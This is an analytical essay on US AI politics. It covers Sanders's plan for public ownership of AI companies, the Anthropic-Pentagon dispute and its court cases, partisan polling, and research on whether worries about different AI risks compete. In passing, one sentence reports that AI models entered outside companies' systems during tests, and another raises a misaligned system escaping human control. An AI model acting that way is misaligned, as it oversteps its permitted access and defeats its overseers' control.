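Sanders makes the case against billionaires in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, arguing that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should not go only to Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and "other moguls". On the right, Bannon's programme *War Room* also attacks the power of a few unelected technologists, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

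Conservatives have also complained about the companies' politics. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and right-wing websites have accused chatbots of bias against conservatives. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, went further in February 2026, writing that Amodei "wants nothing more than to try to personally control the US Military" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

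Civil libertarians are more afraid of national security agencies. Gorski and Toomey, in *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it*, warn that the military wants to use AI to "supercharge surveillance against Americans" by monitoring their movements, searches and private associations. Some on the right share this fear. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* criticised a Republican administration on the same grounds.

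Free-market writers worry about power concentrating in the hands of regulators. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for the technology to be "centrally managed, or potentially even owned by the government", often in the name of safety. A world regulator would be the extreme case, because a developer or country that disagreed with it would have no alternative.

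China is both a rival in this debate and an example of what to avoid. David Sacks, who wants the United States to stay ahead, warned in June 2026 that the country could beat China and still "end up with a CCP-style social credit system", referring to the Chinese Communist Party's monitoring of citizens.

Democrats and Republicans are equally worried about foreign governments using AI for military purposes. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults, 55% of each party were very concerned about other nations using AI against the United States militarily. Voters are more divided over whether Big Tech or big government is the greater threat at home. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in June 2026, 52% thought Big Tech was the greater threat to the country's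 future and 47% thought big government was. In 2019, 58% had chosen big government and 35% Big Tech. Republicans were split in 2026, and very conservative voters still feared government more, by 11 points.

### Sanders's plan for public ownership

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. According to the bill's summary, it would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. The tax would be due 90 days after the law took effect. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations.

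The text published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders requires the government to hold half of all shares immediately after the tax. A company with 100 shares that pays with new shares would therefore have to issue 100 more, because issuing 50 would give the government only a third of the total.

The shares would go into a fund that would pay out 5% of its value each year. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that this could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. The payments would use nearly all of this money at first, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that the bill also promises.

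A commission of seven would vote the fund's shares and could block company decisions. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One member would represent expertise in AI safety, and others would represent labour, privacy and public safety. No party could hold more than four seats, though four would still be a majority. Sanders objects that fewer than a dozen "oligarchs" control AI, but his plan would itself give seven people half the votes in every large AI company. The commissioners would answer to elected politicians in a way that owners do not, but this would reassure only people who trust those politicians.

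### Who accepts the remedy?

On 5 June, three days after Sanders announced the plan, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, calling the idea "a partnership in this revolution". Altman had already privately suggested a government stake to administration officials. Sacks objected that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". He shares Sanders's fear of concentrated power but thinks this remedy would concentrate it further. The Center Square quotes one policy analyst who called the bill "nutty" and others who expected AI companies to move abroad, although the bill includes rules to stop them from avoiding the tax that way.

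Ordinary Republicans were more receptive. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June about requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random part of the sample was told that Sanders had proposed it. Among the rest, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the idea. Republican support was only 48% among those told about Sanders. If about 300 Republicans saw each version, this 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

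The result looks like the effect of an elite cue, here from an opponent. It could also reflect reasonable inference, since a Republican may suspect that a bill from Sanders contains more than a one-sentence description reveals. Both versions described the same remedy, so dislike of the remedy itself cannot explain the fall.

Trump's own administration has taken stakes in private companies, including the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll in which 52% of independents were in favour and 48% opposed. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of inconsistency, because they called Democrats socialists during Biden's presidency and now hand the government stakes in business.

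A specific deal can also be more popular than the principle behind it. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 56% of voters disapproved of government ownership of private companies, yet 43% favoured the Intel stake and 38% opposed it. Verasight's high figures may therefore depend on its attractive description of a fund "owned by the American public", which did not mention the losses to existing shareholders, including people with pensions. The People's Policy Project (2026), in *Popularist Public Ownership*, instead asked Democratic voters about public "ownership and operation" of several industries. Far more supported it for AI than opposed it, but the article reports majorities only for health care, the electrical grid and railways.

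None of these polls shows how many people share Sanders's diagnosis but reject his plan, because none reports the answers to both questions together. An older survey suggests that a milder policy has wide support. In October 2023, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans would regulate large technology companies as public utilities. That 7-point partisan gap is smaller than the 23-point gap over Sanders's plan when the question didn't name him.

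### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in mid-February that an official thought Anthropic might disapprove of its software's role in a military raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon.

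Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

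Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco appointed by Biden, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during important operations. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was continuing in November.

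Both sides said they were resisting an abuse of power. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier could not expect "a private veto over lawful operations" and that officials accountable to voters should make decisions about war. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, thought the law was aimed at saboteurs. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

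The dispute did not divide elites neatly by party. Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, had appointed Henderson. A D.C. Circuit order (2026) shows outside briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, retired military leaders and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. Industry groups sided with Anthropic in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only brief for the government. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

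### Principle or party?

Voters divided much more sharply by party, but only on some questions. The first five rows below come from Morning Consult's poll of 25 February, two days before the government acted. The last comes from Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, which polled 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
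|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how others use their products | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 |
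| The government should not use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Anthropic is right, rather than Hegseth | 78% | 14% | 64 |

The parties almost agree on the constitutional principle but are far apart when a question names Hegseth, probably in large part because respondents take cues from the names. Only 12% of adults had heard "a lot" about the dispute in February, so many people would have known little about it in March beyond the names. But the last row also differs in its pollster, sample and date, and by then Trump had publicly attacked the company. The question about emergency laws, as Morning Consult reports it, named no one, yet the parties still differed by 28 points, perhaps because respondents pictured the current administration using those laws.

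Republicans could side with Hegseth and still oppose mass surveillance. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* points out that the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. On this view, Anthropic already had the protection it wanted. That argument depends on how well the law prevents mass surveillance, and Gorski and Toomey think Congress needs to strengthen the law.

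Some Republicans did oppose the administration's position when a question put surveillance first. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,251 likely voters in which 52% of Republicans said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. Demand Progress campaigns against such surveillance, but the result is consistent with Morning Consult's finding on warrants.

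Democrats don't seem to believe, as a general principle, that companies should decide. In June, Verasight asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government. That answer is compatible with backing Anthropic in March, because deciding whether a model is safe is different from deciding what the military may do with it. Still, many Democrats who backed Anthropic may have been opposing Hegseth or surveillance rather than defending a company's right to set terms. The dispute had not clearly made Anthropic a partisan brand either, since its reputation scores in the Axios Harris poll published in May barely differed by party.

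A better test would be to ask people about the same demand under a Democratic president. If Republicans then defended the company and Democrats defended the Pentagon, party loyalty would explain their answers better than any view about power.

### Could safety rules concentrate power?

Some critics think rules meant to prevent misaligned AI could give too much power to the people who enforce them. If developers need a licence to train the most powerful models, an official decides who may build them. Large companies can afford the tests and lawyers more easily than small ones, so fewer companies remain. A government that wants something from the industry then has fewer companies to pressure, and can threaten to withdraw their licences. Sacks made part of this argument in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to serve a company's own interests.

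The Pentagon dispute makes the last step more believable. An administration used a law about supply-chain security against a company that had openly refused a contract term. Under a licensing law, a similar administration might be able to stop a company from developing advanced AI at all, which would be a much stronger threat than losing military business.

But the administration did this without any licensing law, so leaving AI unregulated does not protect companies from political pressure. It also doesn't keep power dispersed, because a few companies already control the most advanced models. Critics of licensing also have to consider that a misaligned system that escaped human control would take power from everyone. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes that the government build its own AI capacity while regulating the industry. This would make the government less dependent on the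 companies it oversees, but it would also give the government more power.

The risk depends heavily on the type of rule. Officials have little discretion under a rule that requires companies to publish safety tests, but a great deal if they can block releases. Lawmakers could limit that power by specifying the grounds for blocking a release and allowing companies to appeal. The September ruling suggests that appeals may offer weak protection when officials cite national security.

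Verasight's survey offers indirect evidence of how voters see these differences.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety test results | 90% | 88% |
| Independent third parties must review powerful models | 91% | 87% |
| The government may block a model found to pose a risk | 83% | 80% |
| Companies must transfer half their stock to a public fund (Sanders not named) | 82% | 59% |

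Republican support falls as the proposals interfere more with companies, but it falls sharply only at public ownership. The power to block a model "found to pose a risk" is easy to support because the wording assumes that the finding is correct. Republican support was lower in a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, which asked about a formal government review before companies could widely release the most advanced models. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it.

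Voters may also accept an international authority for a narrow purpose. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, asked people to consider arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Afterwards, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans supported the treaty, though overall support had fallen from 81% in 2024 to 74%. A body that inspects weapons would have far less power than one that decides who may build advanced AI, so this result is weak evidence on whether voters would accept a general world regulator.

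People agree less on who should hold such powers. When Morning Consult asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% the military and 14% AI companies, while 25% were unsure. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Yet 81% of Verasight's respondents would let the government block a risky model. If both figures describe the same public, at least 48% of adults would give this power to a government they do not expect to regulate AI well.

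That overlap does not show that voters fear a regulator with too much power, because someone who doubts that the government will regulate AI "effectively" may expect it to be too weak, too slow or too friendly with the companies. No known poll has asked people to weigh the danger of uncontrolled AI directly against the danger of giving a regulator too much power over it.

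## Do worries about different AI risks compete or reinforce each other?

Reducing one AI risk can increase another. A licensing law, for example, might make misaligned AI less likely but give officials more power. Many people think worries about different risks also compete for attention. Since 2023, critics of warnings about human extinction have argued that these warnings distract from harms AI already causes. Some people who fear extinction complain that smaller problems distract from the one that could kill everyone.

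Crowding out means that worry or attention given to one risk leaves less for another. It could happen in people's minds, if someone who becomes more afraid of extinction worries less about losing their job, or in the media, if an editor drops a story about biased software to make room for one about superintelligence. It could also happen in foundations and legislatures, which have limited money and time. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because people can stay worried about a danger after newspapers and politicians stop discussing it.

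### The finite pool of worry

In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear displaces an old one. In an early test, Argentine farmers rated their worry about politics, the weather and prices from 0 to 10 while planning their crops. They then repeated the exercise after receiving a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the weather rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed.

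The 2008 financial crisis seemed to have a similar effect. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who called climate change a "very serious" problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009. But Congress was also fighting over a climate bill in 2009, so party conflict may explain part of the fall.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a better test because it was sudden and affected almost everyone. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, their answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets mentioning "climate"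 more than halved, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Youth climate strikes and Australian wildfires also took place between the two surveys, and could have offset a fall in worry caused by the pandemic.

In the United States too, Facebook users shared 80% fewer links about climate change as Covid spread in spring 2020, according to *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022). *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite but found little evidence that worry is.

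The team's earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports that when a person's worry about Covid rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. It also reports that Covid news displaced news about climate change and terrorism but came with more news about unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was damaging. A new threat, including one from AI, may therefore draw attention to problems people connect with it and away from others.

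The evidence is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, cite an experiment in which mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. But in their own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, the people hit hardest by the war were the most worried about the climate. Of those who said the war had changed their life completely, 56% were worried about suffering extreme weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a catastrophe makes people more alert to other dangers. Another possible explanation is that some people habitually choose the end of any scale, and so report both a completely changed life and great worry about the weather.

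### Sixteen worries that rise together

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control caused the most concern. Job losses came fourth, concentration of power fifth, handing over more and more control to AI seventh and superintelligence thirteenth, though many neighbouring items were too close to rank reliably. The average rating was above 2 ("somewhat concerned") for every problem except the possibility that AI systems might suffer.

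People who were more worried about one problem tended to be more worried about all the others. The correlation was positive for every pair of concerns and averaged 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.48, one worry accounts for about 23% of the variation in another (0.48²). If answers follow a bell curve, someone with above-average worry about job losses has about a 66% chance of above-average worry about, say, superintelligence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

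The researchers also report that a single factor, which they interpret as overall concern about AI, accounts for about half the variation in all 16 answers. This is nearly the same finding as the correlation between answers, though they present it as a second piece of evidence. If every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.48, one factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51%, of the variation.

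A habit of giving strong answers probably inflates the correlation, because all 16 questions used the same scale and a higher answer always meant more concern. Suppose this habit accounts for a share *s* of the variation in each answer, and real worries have a correlation of ρ. The observed correlation is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)ρ.

If the habit accounts for 20% of the variation, the correlation between real worries is (0.48 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.35. It would be zero only if the habit accounted for 48%. Careless answers have the opposite effect, because random errors make worries look less related than they are. The true correlation is therefore uncertain but probably positive.

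A positive correlation still doesn't show that worries reinforce each other, or even that they don't compete. The survey does rule out the possibility that everyone has the same fixed amount of worry to divide among 16 problems, because the average correlation would then be slightly negative, at −1/15 or about −0.07. But some people may have more worry to divide than others. Suppose Ana has 40 units to divide among AI risks and Ben has 20. Ana will probably worry more than Ben about jobs, power and loss of control alike, which produces a positive correlation between people. Yet if alarming news about jobs leads Ana to move five units to that problem, her other worries must shrink. To detect this, researchers have to follow the same people over time, as Evensen and colleagues did, or change one worry in an experiment.

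Political views were only weakly related to these worries in October 2025. More conservative people were somewhat less concerned about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). These correlations account for only about 5% and 3% of the variation. They fit the theory of worldviews, since both questions concern equality. Conservatism was not notably related to concern about concentration of power, perhaps because the definition mentioned "individuals, corporations, or governments", so people could think of whichever group they already distrusted. Clearer Thinking reported only correlations stronger than 0.15, so politics may have been more weakly related to the other worries.

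The survey took place four months after Pew found the parties equally concerned about AI, and before the 2026 party gap opened. Conservatives might now be less worried than others about more of the 16 problems. The worries might also be more closely correlated, because a group that becomes more alarmed about AI in general will report more worry on every question. A higher correlation in a new survey could therefore reflect partisanship rather than one worry increasing another.

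### What extinction headlines do to other worries

Experiments can show how increasing one worry affects others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

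Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so a few would look significant by chance, and the last column corrects for this.

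| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
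| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a great impact | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If anything, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, rather than distracting them from that risk. Every group still saw immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

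One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the third experiment did not reproduce this. The unadjusted p-values imply that the two estimates are about equally precise, so averaging them gives a rough combined estimate. The average is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, which is compatible with no effect or a small distraction. The two estimates also differ by slightly more than chance would usually produce. Half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the headlines may have worked differently in the two countries.

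Even where both worries rose, people's priorities could have shifted. In the first experiment, the headlines raised the rating for existential harm by 0.28 points and the rating for immediate harm by 0.18, which narrowed the gap between them by 0.1 points. That gap might influence someone who must choose which problem to write to their representative about, but a shift this small is unlikely to change many choices.

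Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Years of coverage could have a larger effect, or people could stop noticing it. In the petition experiment on AI and jobs, the effects of a political statement had disappeared after about two months. Hoes and Gilardi also measured how likely and how serious people judged each harm to be, which is related to worry but not the same.

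These experiments provide little evidence about competition between AI risks in the media, because the control group read nothing and the extinction headlines therefore did not replace other news. A newspaper reader has limited time, so a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

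### Which warnings move people to act?

Campaigners have to choose which danger to talk about, even if the public can worry about several. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

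Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality.

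The authors are campaigners from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and their stated aim is to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to prove ineffective. But they were also arguing for a strategy built on everyday harms, and they wrote the messages themselves. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could sharply lower its average, as happened with mental health.

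This method shows which messages people prefer, but not how strongly any message moves them. Someone moved by all 18 messages would have to reject as many as someone moved by none. The themes compete because the researchers made participants choose between them, as Quinnipiac did when it asked whether people were more worried about autonomous AI or human misuse. The results are good evidence that a campaign that can run only one advertisement should talk about jobs, but they don't show that talking about jobs makes people care less about extinction.

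Trippenbach and colleagues are counting on the worries to reinforce each other. They hope that people who mobilise over jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They see a hopeful sign in online searches for "AI regulation", which were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. But people who searched after those reports may have wanted rules only for chatbots.

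Politicians could also satisfy that demand too easily. Psychologists have observed a "single action bias", in which people take one step against a danger, feel less worried and do nothing else. For example, farmers worried about climate change tended to change how they grew crops, change how they sold them or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one. A law on children's chatbots could similarly reassure voters who had begun to worry about AI in general. The message tests covered only the choice of message, so they don't show whether support would carry over to other rules.

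### The distraction argument

On 30 May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off. They argued that AI was already harming people and that governments could act on those harms without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. They therefore concluded that extreme risks should be part of the discussion but "should not dominate it".

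They also distrusted the company heads who had signed. In their view, history suggests that the greatest danger from a technology is that the people who control it will use it to gain wealth and power. The company heads were well placed to do this, and the rules they proposed would strengthen their position. In June, a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, added that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Such talk, it argued, also lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists decide who counts as an expert.

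A milder version of the argument has survived. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need rules.

Some of these objections are about whether extinction deserves to be a priority, not whether it crowds out other concerns. Moving attention towards extinction is sensible if the danger is real and near, but any attention is wasted if the danger is negligible. Measuring attention cannot settle that disagreement. The contrast between present harms and future risks is also less clear than it was in 2023, because AI models have since entered outside companies' systems during tests.

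People who fear extinction reply that accusations of distraction are usually false. Learning about a new risk from a technology rarely makes people less afraid of the old ones, and the same measure can often serve several purposes. Governments that track large AI training runs to prevent a catastrophe, for example, could use the same information against disinformation campaigns. Lazar and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, similarly argued that institutions built to deal with today's harms would be better prepared for new ones.

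A remedy for one AI risk may not help with another. Removing bias from a hiring program, for example, does nothing to keep a more powerful system under human control. Some people who fear extinction from AI therefore worry that easier problems will absorb the talent and money needed to prevent it.

In April 2025, responding to Hoes and Gilardi's study, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had abandoned it more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individuals, which the study tested, from distraction among the groups that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. In his view, people campaigning on extinction and people campaigning on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

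### Competition for news coverage

Extinction appears to take up too little news coverage to crowd out much reporting on other AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort about 47,700 mentions of AI risks in world news. Only 3.5% concerned human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, compared with 31% for societal risks and 19% for legal and rights-related ones. If journalists had given that space to the other risks in proportion, coverage of each would have grown by less than 4%. Risks to do with power and social structure made up only 1% of mentions, and extinction stories are unlikely to be the main reason they are neglected.

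A count of mentions can underestimate influence, because a front-page warning from famous scientists reaches more people than a short report on a court case. But a prominent story may also draw readers to the subject of AI. During the pandemic, Covid coverage displaced news about unrelated threats, while news about the economy increased. If AI coverage follows the same pattern, warnings about extinction should draw attention to other AI risks and away from subjects such as climate change.

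Google search data give weak support to this idea. Interest in extinction from AI rose sharply in spring 2023. Then and afterwards, people searched for several prominent critics of AI's present harms, and for the organisations they work with, about as often as before or more often. A statistical model of searches from January 2022 onwards controls for general interest in AI. In it, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction goes with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other estimates are too close to zero to interpret. Other news could have driven both kinds of search, so the model cannot show that one caused the other.

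### Competition for money and legislative time

Crowding out is more plausible for money and legislative time, which are more clearly limited than worry. But early signs after spring 2023 did not show campaigners on present harms losing out. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of present harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on such harms.

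Governments did not drop these issues either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills that year on issues such as deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four discussions of risk were related to extinction. The government said it chose these because other international bodies were already working on bias, misinformation and job losses.

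None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing after the release of ChatGPT, so a group's income could have risen, but by less than it would have without the warnings. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may have been under way before the statement appeared. It is equally possible that fear of extinction made politicians willing to legislate on AI at all, and that campaigners on other harms then added their own clauses.

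Whether AI risks compete within institutions therefore remains largely untested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against the idea that worrying about one risk distracts individuals from others, but notes that they leave open questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could count grants, hearings and bills on each risk before and after a sudden rise in concern about extinction. They would also need a comparison, such as countries where the same warnings received little coverage.

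### When one worry discredits another

Concern about one AI risk can make people dismiss another, even when there is enough attention for both. Some people who fear extinction from AI think this happened in Washington because of the word "safety". Campaigners and companies had used it for efforts to prevent bias and discrimination, and many conservatives regard those efforts as political censorship. They say the word became so unwelcome in the Trump administration that officials stopped listening before they heard about loss of control, although many were willing to discuss that risk once someone explained it. Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" shows hostility to the efforts against bias, but nobody has measured how far that hostility spread to concerns about loss of control.

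Kahan's theory gives a reason to expect that combining warnings about different AI risks could weaken them. If concern about bias signals membership of one political group, a warning that combines bias with loss of control may signal the same thing. Some listeners would then reject both parts, including one they might have accepted on its own. Likewise, a conservative complaint about censorship by chatbots could make Democrats suspicious of a wider warning about corporate power.

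A long list of dangers also lets opponents attack the one that sounds least plausible and ignore the rest. A campaign that mentions every risk to attract as many supporters as possible could therefore end up only as credible as its weakest claim.

An experiment could test whether one worry discredits another by warning some people about loss of control alone and others about loss of control plus either racial bias or censorship of conservatives. If worries add up, the combined warnings should be at least as persuasive to everyone as the single warning. If one worry can discredit another, Republicans should find the warning about loss of control less believable when it appears with one about racial bias, and Democrats when it appears with one about censorship of conservatives. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about one kind of risk at a time, so their study did not test this.

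## State AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

State legislators decided which AI worries to put into law years before Congress took up the subject. They passed some early AI bills unanimously and others on party lines. When Congress later tried to stop states from passing such laws, family campaigners, trade unions, states' rights conservatives and AI safety groups objected.

### How state AI bills became partisan

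In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) compared what state legislators thought about AI with how they voted on it. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also used hearings, testimony and votes to trace AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

The legislators agreed more about AI's risks than about how to address them. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans wanted formal government regulation. Most of the other Republicans preferred lighter oversight. There is little sign here of solution aversion, in which people play down a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy.

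Opinions also depended on what AI was used for. Some 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed its benefits, compared with 53% and 48% for product and content recommendations.

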